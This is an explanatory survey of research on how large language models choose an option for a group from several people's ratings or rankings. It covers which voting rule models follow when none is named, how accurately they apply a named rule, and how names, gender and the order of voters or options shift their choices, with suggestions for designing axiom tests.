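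In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet, problems such as assigning houses to people or pairing members of two groups. The solutions had to meet standards like Pareto efficiency, or stability, which means that no two people would rather be with each other than with their partners. The models often appeared to aim for one of these standards and then picked an outcome that failed it, even when they only had to choose from a list. These are allocation and matching problems, so the results give a reason to test choices made for a group directly, but they don't show what those tests would find.

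### What has and has not been tested directly

No published study appears to have given a model complete ballots and tested it against the whole set of axioms. Bachmann and colleagues propose how to measure violations but report no experiments. Du comes closest to providing complete ballots, with prompts that contain every rating two users gave to five options. But Du only compares the models' choices with the winners under two rules, and doesn't swap the users' ballots or move an option up to see whether the choice changes.

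The available evidence comes from related kinds of experiment. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests models' own choices against six axioms, including transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also tests models' own choices, using paired prompts that swap the order of two options and counting a changed answer as a violation. Neither study involves several people who disagree. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) uses a real election with several voters, but the model casts one of the ballots and a fixed rule picks the winner.

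The nearest evidence on anonymity comes from audits that change a person's name or demographic group, and from studies of models that arbitrate disputes. Studies of models that judge which of two texts is better, or that recommend products to a single user, provide evidence on whether the order and labelling of options affect the choice. All these experiments can reveal that a model is sensitive to something that should not matter, but they provide less evidence of how strong the effect is when there are ballots to count. A model that prefers whichever text comes first, when the two are about equally good, might still choose correctly when all five friends rank the second restaurant higher. None of these experiments comes close to testing consistency.

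## Which voting rule does a model follow when it is told none?

On the evidence so far, a model follows no single voting rule when it is given ballots but not told how to combine them. It picks the additive winner for some groups and the least-misery winner for others, and rewording the request changes how often it picks each. The main evidence is Du's experiment, which tested only groups of two.

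### Two users and five options

Each of Du's profiles contains two users' ratings of five options, and the model has to recommend one option for both users. Du filled 1,000 profiles with random whole numbers from 0 to 10. Another 1,000 contain the ratings that pairs of real people gave to five films they had both rated in MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from half a star to five stars. In 600 profiles of each set, the additive rule and the least-misery rule pick different options. Du tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus.

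Du prints one of the random profiles, shown here with each option's sum and lowest rating underneath.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lowest | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C, which gets 10 points to D's 8. The least-misery rule picks D, because both users rate it 4 and the first user rates C only 1. The users' rankings don't decide between C and D either, since the first user prefers D, the second prefers C, and the Borda rule gives both options 5 points. D is at least as good as each of the other three options for both users and better for at least one.

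When the request left the choice of method to the model, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose C and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D. The next table gives the percentage of recommendations that matched the additive winner across the 600 conflicting profiles in each set, first with no instruction about the method and then with the choice left to the model.

| | Random ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, model decides | Film ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, model decides |
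| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2 | 81.0 | 60.9 | 86.0 |

With no instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol almost always chose the additive winner on random ratings but did so little more than half the time on film ratings. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least-misery winner. Du doesn't test why the results differ. This may be because film ratings move in half-star steps and cluster together, so the additive winner probably leads by less and a model has less reason to recommend it when it would leave one user unhappy.

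A model can choose the additive winner without adding up the ratings. In the printed profile, a model that picked the option with the highest single rating would also choose C, because the second user rated it 9. Du also notes that the labels describe the option chosen, not the method behind it.

At least 97.5 percent of each model's recommendations in the table were Pareto-efficient, since at most 2.5 percent matched neither rule. When either rule has a single winner, that winner is always Pareto-efficient, because an option that dominated it would have a higher sum and a lowest rating at least as high.

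### When the user keeps or gives away the choice of rule

Du ran every profile with three prompt wordings. One did not specify who should choose the method. Another told the model not to decide how to trade off the two users' preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The third authorised the model to choose a reasonable method and asked for a brief explanation.

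With no instruction, the models recommended one option on 93 to 98 percent of the conflicting profiles. When users reserved the choice of rule for themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended one option once in 1,200 replies, and the other two models never did. The models nearly always listed the option each rule would select and asked which rule the user wanted. So the models can recognise that the choice of rule matters, but they usually make that choice themselves unless someone raises it.

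Models told to consult the users still usually recommended an option when there was nothing to trade off. In 200 control profiles per set, both users had the same favourite, and GPT-5.6 Sol recommended it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 in 98.5 percent of cases and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 82.8 percent. In another 200, the users had different favourites but the two rules agreed on a winner. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol made a recommendation in 1.0 percent of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 65.3 percent and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 20.3 percent. Asking is defensible in these cases, because a third rule might have picked a different option.

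When the user told the models to choose the method themselves, all three always recommended one option. This instruction also changed which option they recommended. Du compared replies with and without it on the same profiles, keeping only the profiles where both replies matched one of the two rules. On random ratings, the share of replies matching the additive rule fell by 13.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and rose by 8.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 22.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. On film ratings, it rose by 13.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 24.9 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, while the 2.5-point change for GPT-5.6 Sol was within sampling error.

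The request for an explanation may have caused part of this. A model that has to justify itself may favour a choice that it can justify in one line, such as "This option has the highest total." Du notes that the comparison can't separate the two effects. According to Du, an earlier study of group recommendation, *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?* (2025), found that models' explanations did not cleanly match their choices, so explanations are a poor guide to the method a model used.

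### One blended rule or several?

Claude Sonnet 5's share of 43.9 percent does not come from choosing between the two rules at random. Du ran the identical prompt twice on 250 conflicting profiles, and Claude Sonnet 5's choice changed in 20.4 percent of them. Random choice with 44 to 56 odds would have changed it in about 49 percent. Qwen 3.6 Plus's choice changed in 10.0 percent, compared with the 48 percent expected from random choice at its own odds. If those 250 profiles resemble the full set, the ratings mostly determine which rule's winner these two models pick. GPT-5.6 Sol's choice changed in 8.0 percent, close to the 8.6 percent expected from random choice with 95.5 to 4.5 odds, so its rare departures from the additive winner on random ratings may be just noise.

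A model could therefore be applying one fixed rule that lies between the two. Suppose it multiplies the ratings, a method used in bargaining theory. In the printed profile, C scores 1 × 9 = 9 and D scores 4 × 4 = 16, so the model picks D, and Du's coding counts this as a least-misery choice. If the first user rated C at 3 instead of 1, C would score 27, so the model would pick C and the coding would count this as an additive choice. The table could show a mix of the two even if the model always multiplied.

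A fixed rule responds only to the ratings. On the same profiles, Qwen 3.6 Plus shifted by more than 20 points when the user let it choose the method, and random variation between runs doesn't produce a large shift in one direction. The wording of the request therefore affects how the model combines the ballots, even when it expresses no preference between methods.

The subject matter may also affect the choice. Du presented the same 250 profiles as choices between restaurants and between travel options. GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice in 15.2 percent of cases for restaurants and 14.8 percent for travel, against 8.0 percent for an identical rerun. Qwen 3.6 Plus changed its choice in 17.6 and 14.4 percent of cases, against 10.0 percent for a rerun. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 20.0 and 24.0 percent, against 20.4 percent, which is little evidence of an effect beyond noise. Du concludes that the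 shares describe a model's behaviour under particular conditions, not a stable policy.

Two other studies also make a mixture of rules more plausible, though neither asked models to choose one option for several people. Hosseini and colleagues asked four models to construct allocations without stating a goal, and the models usually tried the textbook algorithm for the problem. When the same models had to pick the allocation they preferred from a list, they favoured the one with the best total of ranks, so the standard depended on how the researchers posed the task. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that a mixture of several coherent orderings often predicts models' own preferences between pairs of options better than a single ordering does.

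Du's experiment also has only two users, so the only possible majority is unanimous, and it can't show whether a model would respect a 3 to 2 vote for B among the five friends. Its 2,000 profiles don't include ballots written as text or conversations in which people change their minds. Other work on models that serve several people hasn't filled these gaps. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, tests whether a model complies with explicit policies and leaves general aggregation to future research.

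### Can models apply a rule once someone names it?

Language models can apply a named voting rule to small groups. They scored perfectly in Du's 1,500 trials with a named rule, but each of those profiles held only ten ratings.

In *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) generated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight members with 5, 10, 25 or 50 options, so each prompt contained between 10 and 400 ratings. They told the model in words which of four rules to apply: additive, least misery, approval voting (which picks the option with the most ratings above a threshold) or "most pleasure" (which picks the option with the highest single rating).

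The four models tested were small enough to run on a local computer. The largest, Phi4, has 14 billion parameters and was almost perfect up to 80 ratings. From 100 ratings upward, all four became less accurate. Across all numbers of ratings, accuracy was 83 percent for Phi4, 73 percent for Mistral and 56 percent for both Llama and Gemma. The models did best on most pleasure, at 82 percent, where the result depends on a single high rating, and worst on least misery, at 58 percent.

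Even these figures come from lenient scoring. When several options tied, Waterschoot and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained any one of them. Mistral returned 3.8 options on average when the correct lists averaged 2.9, which may partly explain its good scores on large groups.

The layout of the ballots had a large effect. With 200 ratings, Phi4 found a correct winner 53 percent of the time when the prompt listed the ratings option by option, and 24 percent when it listed them person by person. With 400 ratings, it did so 40 and 16 percent of the time. This is probably because the additive and least-misery rules both use all the ratings of one option, and the first layout puts those ratings side by side. People who paste in their friends' wishes one after another are using the less accurate layout. Both layouts contain the same ratings, so whenever the layout changes the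 answer, the model has responded to something that no voting rule takes into account.

Worked examples helped far more than any other change. Adding three to the prompt raised Phi4's accuracy on groups with 50 options from 57 to 85 percent. Asking for an explanation raised it by 2 points, and replacing the anonymous labels with film titles lowered it by 4.

Newer models can handle larger profiles, but they still have a limit. Du's perfect score doesn't show that the limit is gone, because Phi4 was also nearly perfect at ten ratings. Hosseini and colleagues ran a harder test, but with rankings instead of ratings. They asked models how many people in a profile prefer one option to another, the count N(x, y) that Condorcet's method requires for every pair of options. With 50 people ranking 50 options, GPT-5.2 was right on all 30 questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro on 90 percent and Claude-4.5-Sonnet on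 70 percent. With 100 people and 100 options, their accuracy fell to 40, 57 and 13 percent, respectively. The fourth model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, never gave a correct count at either size.

When the three better models gave wrong answers on the larger profiles, they were off by about three to five votes on average. An error of three votes can reverse a 52 to 48 result but not a 60 to 40 one. When the models could write and run code, the errors due to size disappeared on questions with a definite answer. The models Hosseini and colleagues tested are already several releases old, and newer ones may count larger profiles accurately without code. For large groups, it still makes sense to have the model run a program.

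### Filling gaps in the ballots

Models also silently fill in missing parts of a ballot. Hosseini and colleagues study this with questions that the stated preferences do not always answer. The questions require looking up one item in one person's ranking, comparing items for one person, counting across people, or producing a complete allocation or matching.

For the counting questions, the researchers cut each person's ranking at a random point in its second half. With 50 people, GPT-5.2 then answered 40 percent of the questions correctly, Claude-4.5-Sonnet 30 percent, Gemini-2.5-Pro 10 percent and gpt-oss-120b none. Many wrong answers exactly matched the count a model would get by assuming that anyone who listed the first option but not the second prefers the first. Multiplying each model's error rate by the share of its errors that match this count puts such answers at about 80 percent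 of the total for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 50 percent for GPT-5.2 and 30 percent for Claude-4.5-Sonnet. With 100 people, the same calculation gives 43, 20 and 13 percent, as plain miscounts make up more of the errors.

Hosseini and colleagues call the assumption unwarranted, which is debatable. Someone who ranks 30 restaurants and leaves out the 31st may well like it less, and the researchers treat unranked options as unacceptable in their own matching tasks. The stronger complaint is that the model gives one number without mentioning the assumption. The paper's abstract also states the findings less cautiously than its statistical appendix, which reports that the gap between answerable and unanswerable counting questions depends on the model.

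The result is much clearer for comparisons between bundles of items, which concern one person's ranking. If Ana ranks four dishes, we can't tell from her ranking alone whether she would rather have her first and fourth choices together or her second and third. Every model, with every type of ranking, chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item in at least 80 percent of such cases, even when the other bundle was much larger, sometimes with more than 20 items. The models stated this as an assumption in at most 17 percent of replies.

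A general warning that preferences may not determine an answer raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on the unanswerable bundle questions from 0 to 80 percent, but cut its accuracy on the answerable ones from 100 to 43 percent. Du's instruction to consult the user had fewer side effects, though it was tested on newer models and much smaller problems.

### What a changing rule does to an axiom test

The additive and least-misery rules both satisfy monotonicity, but a model that switches between them may violate it. For example, a model might add the two users' ratings unless their ratings of the additive winner differ by nine points or more, in which case it applies the least-misery rule. In the printed profile, the users rate C at 1 and 9, a difference of eight, so the model adds the ratings and picks C. If the second user then raises C to 10, the difference reaches nine and the model switches to D,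 so C loses because its rating rose.

Consistency can fail in the same way. Suppose two pairs of people both have the ratings in the printed profile, and the model adds up ratings for pairs but protects the worst-off member in groups of four. It then picks C for each pair but D for all four together. Both rules satisfy consistency when each group has a single winner, so the violation comes entirely from the model switching between them.

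A tester can check Pareto efficiency and unanimity one answer at a time, so they are less likely to fail when a model switches between rules. If every rule the model uses avoids dominated options, the model avoids them however it switches. Switching also preserves anonymity and neutrality as long as names, labels and order don't affect which rule the model uses.

A tester can separate bad choices of rule from bad arithmetic by running each test twice, once with a named rule and once without. A model that violates monotonicity while applying the additive rule has miscalculated. If it passes with a named rule and fails without one, the failure probably comes from switching between rules, and naming a rule in the prompt may fix it. Some systems, such as the one in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), instead have the model choose from a list of rules for each group, which at least makes the choice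 visible.

The results of an axiom test also apply only to the wording the tester used. Adding one sentence to the prompt moved Qwen 3.6 Plus's results by more than 20 points on identical ballots, so a violation rate measured with "recommend one option for us" may not hold for "choose whatever method seems fair". Testers should use the prompt that people will actually send, or several versions if it varies.

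## Does the choice depend on who the voters are?

Related experiments suggest that a model's choice can depend on who the voters are, especially when the vote is close. When language models judge a dispute between two people, they side with the woman more often than with the man, and when they decide on one applicant at a time, the applicant's gender, age and ethnic background affect their decisions. None of these experiments gives a model a complete preference profile, so they leave open how much such details would matter when there is a clear majority.

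### Exchanging the people and keeping the ballots

One way to test anonymity is to keep every ballot in place and change only details about the voters, such as their names, genders, ages or job titles.

There are two ways to do that. An exchange trades names within the group, as with Ana and Carla, while a substitution replaces Ana with someone outside it, say Andrew. Anonymity covers only exchanges. A model that passes every substitution ignores identity, so it also passes every exchange, but a model that passes every exchange can still fail a substitution. For example, a model might add up ratings for a group of women and apply the least-misery rule to a group of men. Exchanging names within either group changes nothing, yet the women and the men can get different restaurants from identical ballots.

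The choice of names matters too. Exchanging Ana and Carla is a weak test because a model probably associates both names with the same gender and a similar age. Exchanging Ana and Dario is a stronger test.

### When two people disagree

*Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Levy, Adler and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing what happens when two voters exchange ballots. It uses 29 scenarios in which a married couple disagrees, for example about sending their children to private or public school. The prompt names both partners, and the model must pick which one is right. The study also swaps the names, so that Michael holds in one version the view that Amelia holds in the other. An anonymous aggregator would favour the same view both times.

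All thirteen models favoured women over people with gender-neutral names, and those over men. Levy and colleagues scored each answer −1 for the partner named first and +1 for the partner named second. With S(M, W) for the average score when the man comes first and S(W, M) when the woman does, their measure of bias is

B = S(M, W) − S(W, M).

Any general preference for the first or second name cancels out. The share of judgments in the woman's favour is ½ + B/4. This share was 55 percent for Llama 2 70B, 60 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model.

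Levy and colleagues attribute the decline across OpenAI's models to safety training, but those models also differed in other ways. The figure rose for Meta's models, from 55 percent for Llama 2 70B to about 67 percent for Llama 3 70B, though both had safety training.

All of these models are now old, but two 2026 studies with different designs found an effect in the same direction in newer models. *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad et al., 2026) used 11,270 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each post into four versions, one for each combination of the writer's and the other party's gender (man or woman). Four models then judged the writer in every version.

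Making the writer a woman lowered the odds of blame by 9 to 52 percent, depending on the model. Making the other party a woman had a larger effect, multiplying the writer's odds of blame by 2.7 to 9.2, although the models were not judging the other party.

Those are substitutions, but the same regression also gives the effect of an exchange, which is the sum of the two coefficients. It compares a man who writes about a woman with a woman who writes about a man. The man's odds of being blamed are higher by a factor of about 3 for Qwen-32B, 5 for a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, 14 for GPT-5 mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 70B.

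Few verdicts change, because in most of these conflicts either one party is clearly at fault or no one is. Sharma and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70 percent of readers agreed. Switching one party's gender changed 5.2 percent of Llama's verdicts and 19.1 percent of Qwen's, and the other two models fell in between.

Some of those flips are noise. The researchers ran 150 posts five times in each version, and GPT-5 mini's verdict matched the majority of its five runs 90 to 93 percent of the time. When five runs split 4 to 1, 20 percent of them differ from the majority, but 40 percent of the possible pairs disagree. Two runs of the same version must therefore have disagreed between 10 and 20 percent of the time, and GPT-5 mini's flip rate of 10.7 percent falls within that range.

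The evidence for a gender effect is therefore that 64 to 73 percent of the flips favoured women. If a model blames the writer with probability p in one version and q in the other, flips one way occur with probability p(1 − q) and flips the other way with probability q(1 − p). The difference is p − q, so subtracting the rate of flips against women from the rate in their favour cancels the random flips and leaves the average change in probability, which was 1.7 to 5.2 percentage points.

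The design has a weakness in romantic conflicts, because changing one person's gender also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple. The effect of the other party's gender persisted in all four models when the researchers reran the analysis on 6,855 non-romantic posts. In an audit of 50 rewrites, 8 percent failed to convey the writer's intended gender.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, avoided rewriting by generating 1,298 accounts with placeholders for the people and inserting the genders last. In each account, the writer confesses to something unreasonable and asks for a judgment. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, replied to the accounts. When the account was about a couple, the replies put the whole blame on the writer 23 percentage points more often if the writer was a man. In public disputes, such as a quarrel over credit at work, the gap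 was about 6 points.

Si and colleagues suggest that the gender gap is smaller in public disputes because they give a model less of a relationship to interpret. The gap could also be smaller because the accounts of couples swap both people's genders, whereas the public ones change only the writer's and keep the other party neutral. If the other party's gender matters more, as Sharma and colleagues found, this difference alone should shrink the public gap. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the replies, and a reply that mentions "your girlfriend" reveals the writer's gender, so the grader's own gender bias may have widened the gaps.

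It is unclear how far this applies to a dinner, which has no culprit. It is most relevant to ties. If Ana wants R and Dario wants B, a model that leans towards women would name R in more than half of its runs. If B had a 3 to 2 majority, the same lean would have to outweigh that majority, and none of these studies measures whether it could.

### Names and demographic details without a dispute

Names affect a model's choice even when the people named have expressed no preferences. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) gave models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ just celebrated a 45th birthday", and asked which of two first names fitted better. The names came from lists of the 500 most popular American names for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Half the pairs differed only in decade, and the other half only in gender. Each model gave 60,000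 answers, covering 30 sentences in each of 2,000 rounds.

The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects regression, which estimates the effect of each attribute while allowing for differences between sentences. It predicts the log-odds that the language model picks the second name, based on how the two names differ. In the table, a positive number means the attribute makes a name more likely to be picked. The odds column shows how strongly each language model preferred the name that came first.

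| | Odds of picking the first name | Male | Older | Popular | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 22.1 | −0.44 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.5 | −0.49 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 | −0.58 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.07 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

Position mattered most, so the order in which a prompt lists the voters may affect the choice. Next came gender (average absolute effect 0.51), age (0.34), popularity (0.30) and race (0.12). This ranking did not hold for every model. For Phi-3.5 Mini, age and popularity both outweighed gender, and Llama 3.1 8B had almost no preference apart from position and gender. Popularity and race vary by degree, so the size of their coefficients depends on the scale the researchers used.

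The paper has some careless inconsistencies. The abstract mentions six models but the tables include only five, and the list of models has smaller versions of Llama and Gemma than the regression does. All five are small models from 2024, far behind the ones people use now.

The age effect is partly sound inference. Someone who has just turned 45 is more likely to have a name that was popular in the 1980s than one popular in the 2010s, so the older name is the better answer. How much models favour older names overall therefore depends on how many of the 30 sentences describe adults.

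Choosing between two names is very different from weighing two ballots. The task contains only the names and a sentence, so a slight association can decide it. A log-odds effect of 0.5, about the average for gender, turns an even choice into 62 to 38. If the ballots already made one restaurant 95 percent likely, and the effect added to them in the same way, the probability would rise only to 97 percent. The experiment shows that names carry associations that may affect a model's choice when nothing else separates two people.

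More serious decisions about individuals show the same sensitivity, again mainly in close cases. In *Discrimination by LLMs*, Huijzer and Chen (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o yes-or-no questions about one applicant at a time, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a visa. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, in English and in Dutch. They took their 70 questions from *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), which had found that Claude 2.0 favoured women and non-white applicants and disfavoured people over 60.

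Huijzer and Chen recorded each model's probability of answering yes instead of sampling answers, which removes nearly all the noise between runs. Both models favoured women, younger applicants and African-American applicants when the prompt stated these details outright. The largest gap was for GPT-4o in Dutch, where African-American applicants were 19.5 percentage points more likely to get a yes than European-American ones. That figure covers only the 10 of 70 questions where the average answer was not a near-certain yes or no. Across all 70, the gap was 3.7 points.

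Most of these effects shrank when only a name hinted at gender and background. In English, GPT-4o's coefficient for women fell from 0.107 to 0.007. Effects measured with explicit descriptions therefore probably overstate the effects in group prompts, which normally give names and little else. A prompt that introduces "Ana, a 25-year-old woman" is riskier. Telling the models to disregard demographics helped somewhat. Huijzer and Chen's best instruction, which combined rules, an unbiased role and steps to follow, narrowed the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27 percent on average.

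The studies agree most about gender. They conflict on race. Bhetwal and colleagues' models mostly leaned towards white-associated names, while Huijzer and Chen's favoured African-American applicants. A tester therefore can't assume which voters a model will favour.

### Job titles, assertive wording and frequent messages

In a workplace, a person's role may affect how much their wishes count. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* tests this by giving models conflicting instructions from two to ten users. Each user has a numerical authority level, and the prompt tells the model to follow the user with the higher level. The paper then adds job titles that contradict the levels. In 294 of 368 scenarios, an intern or another junior employee had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that authority depended on who owned the task.

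Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 70.3 percent of the requirements when voters' titles matched their stated levels of authority and 63.6 percent when the two clashed. The researchers took this as a sign that the model relies partly on seniority. The 95 percent interval for the drop runs from 0.9 to 12.5 percentage points, so the effect may be slight. The clash changed the results for GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B by less than a point, so these models followed the stated authority rather than the title.

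The paper also raises the concern that models may favour "assertive wording" or users in frequent roles, but it doesn't test either. In its one related condition, users apply pressure to obtain confidential information, and the results differ little from those without pressure. But refusing to reveal a salary list to an insistent engineer is a different task from deciding how much weight to give an insistent friend's ranking.

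A model can favor assertive people without violating anonymity if the ballots are text, because the wording is part of the ballot. Suppose Bob writes "It has to be R", Carla writes "B would be nice", and the model picks R. If they exchange ballots, Carla's message is now the insistent one, and a model that always yields to insistence still picks R, as anonymity requires. Likewise, a model can give more weight to a friend who sends five messages, if the ballot includes everything that person wrote.

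Detecting this requires a different test, which keeps each person's ranking fixed and varies how firmly or how often they state it. But firm wording can accurately reflect how much someone cares. Asking everyone to rate the options on the same scale would let the tester vary the tone while keeping the strength of preference fixed.

### Which kinds of unequal weight anonymity forbids

Names and genders are the simple case. When they are irrelevant to the decision, they should not count, and under the anonymity axiom no voter gets more weight because of them.

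Anonymity also forbids unequal weights that the group itself has agreed to. Suppose the five friends agree that Ana's ballot counts three times because it is her birthday. In the ratings given earlier, Ana and Bob rate R at 9 and B at 3, while the others rate B at 10 and R at 4. The additive rule now picks R by 48 points to 42. If Ana and Carla exchange ballots and Ana keeps her triple weight, B wins by 56 to 38. The result has changed, so the rule violates anonymity even though it does what everyone agreed. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) shows that exchanging voters cannot change pooled votes when everyone has equal weight.

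A weaker requirement fits the birthday. With w for the list of weights, it is

f(πP, πw) = f(P, w),

which means that the weights travel with the ballots. If Carla has both the birthday and Ana's old ballot, R should win again by 48 to 42. A model that passes this test responds to the birthday and to nothing else about Ana. A tester who expects plain anonymity would penalise the model for following the group's instructions.

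Models don't always respect the authority that users have been given. In one task from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, the model lists which users' instructions it will follow, and a score of 100 means it accepts all the right ones and no others. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9, but GPT-5.4 scored 74.4. Giving the model a register of everyone's role and authority, with a procedure for conflicts, raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy in carrying out instructions by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The paper recommends that authority come from an explicit policy that people can inspect and contest. Bachmann and colleagues propose that the people concerned decide the weights democratically, for instance through a council that consults experts.

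Need is harder to classify because the answer depends on where the prompt mentions it. If Eve's ballot says that peanuts make her ill, the allergy moves with it when she and Dario swap ballots, and a model can give the allergy great weight without violating anonymity. If the prompt instead lists the allergy beside Eve's name, it stays with her when the ballots move. Anonymity then forbids the model from giving her more say, but that is a bad reason to choose a restaurant where she can't eat. Whether such unequal weight is justified is more a question for ethics than for testing.

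A model can also assume that someone has a need because of who they are, even when nobody has mentioned one. Sharma and colleagues had their four models rate the other party in each conflict on a scale from 1 to 10. When the other party was changed to a woman and the conflict stayed the same, the average rating for vulnerability rose by 0.30 to 0.61 points, and the rating for control over the situation fell by 0.15 to 0.22. A tester can separate stated needs from assumed ones by giving the same peanut allergy first to Eve and then to Dario, then running both prompts again without the allergy. The allergy may change the choice of restaurant, but its effect should be the same whichever of them has it, and without it their names should make no difference.

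## Does the choice depend on the order of voters and options?

In experiments on closely matched choices, order often changes what a language model picks, but the size and direction of the effect vary with the model and the task. The experiments used court cases, conflicting instructions and pairs of baby names. None gave a model complete ballots, so this evidence is as indirect as the evidence on names and gender.

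### Two orders in one prompt

Suppose a prompt lists the menu as R, G, B and then gives the ballots from Ana to Eve, and the model answers R. It may have given extra weight to Ana because her ballot comes first, which would violate anonymity. It may have favoured R because R comes first on the menu, which would violate neutrality. It may also have applied the Borda rule, which picks R here and ignores the order of both voters and options.

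A crossed design tests every combination of voter order and option order, so their effects can be measured separately. If both lists are reversed at once, a change in the model's choice could come from either reversal. The invented figures below are the percentage of runs in which a model names R.

| | Ana's ballot first | Eve's ballot first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R first on the menu | 70 | 60 |
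| B first on the menu | 50 | 40 |

Moving Eve to the top of the voter list lowers R by 10 points with either menu, and moving B to the top of the menu lowers R by 20 points with either voter order. A tester who ran only the top-left and bottom-right cells would see a 30-point drop and couldn't tell how much each change contributed. The effects can also cancel out. If a model favours the first voter and is equally biased against the first restaurant on the menu, reversing both lists changes nothing, and the tester wrongly concludes that order doesn't matter.

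The ballot format can confound voter order with restaurant order in this design. If Eve's ballot reads "B, R, G", moving her to the top also makes B the first restaurant listed in the ballots. Writing every ballot in menu order, as in "R: 2nd, G: 3rd, B: 1st", avoids the problem because the restaurants then appear in the same order whichever voter is listed first.

Testing for order effects means changing the menu order, not just swapping the labels R and B throughout the prompt. A model that always names the first restaurant on the menu would answer R before the swap and B after it, as neutrality requires.

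Five voters and three options can be ordered in 120 × 6 = 720 ways. Rotating a list means repeatedly moving its top entry to the bottom. Combining every rotation of the voters with every rotation of the options takes 15 prompts and puts each voter and each option in every position equally often. This is enough to detect a preference for the top or bottom of a list, though it mostly keeps the same entries next to each other.

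### Reversing the parties in a court case

The closest experiment to a test of voter order is in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). Twenty model set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning, judged 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In every case at least one of the original judges had dissented, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the outcome. Other models wrote arguments for each party, and the model acting as judge had to name a winner.

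To test whether order matters, Suttle and Lillis reran the trials in which GPT-4o had argued against GPT-5.1, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments. They chose this pairing because the two advocates differed most in persuasiveness, which should make position matter least. The reversal still changed the winner in 11 to 58 percent of trials, depending on the judge.

Some of these changes come from a steady bias towards one position, and others from unstable answers. When reversal changes the winner, the model has chosen the same position twice. With a for the share of trials in which it chose the first party both times and b for the share in which it chose the second party both times, the reversal rate is a + b, and the share of all verdicts for the first party is

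s = ½ + (a − b)/2.

Suttle and Lillis report the reversal rate and s, which are enough to solve for a and b. Their figures are consistent with 116 trials per model, each run in both orders, and the counts in the last two columns are based on that number.

| | Winner changed (%) | Verdicts for first party (%) | Trials: first party both times | Trials: second party both times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
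| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.2 | 51.3 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2 | 50.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 18.1 | 43.5 | 3 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 21.6 | 40.9 | 2 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24.1 | 56.9 | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 25.9 | 40.5 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8 | 51.3 | 35 | 32 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a steady bias towards whichever party comes second, which nearly all its changes of verdict favoured. GPT-5 nano has no such bias but is extremely unstable. It changed its verdict in slightly more than half the trials, which is more often than if it had tossed a coin each time. In the main experiment it had looked like the hardest judge to persuade, but Suttle and Lillis suspect that this was because it failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

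The paper's text lists eight set-ups with a significant position bias, but its table supports only seven. DeepSeek-reasoner and Qwen3-8B with thinking favoured the first party. Mistral Small, Magistral, Qwen3-32B with thinking and both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second. The text also lists Gemini as favouring the first party, but Gemini chose it 51.3 percent of the time, which is well within chance.

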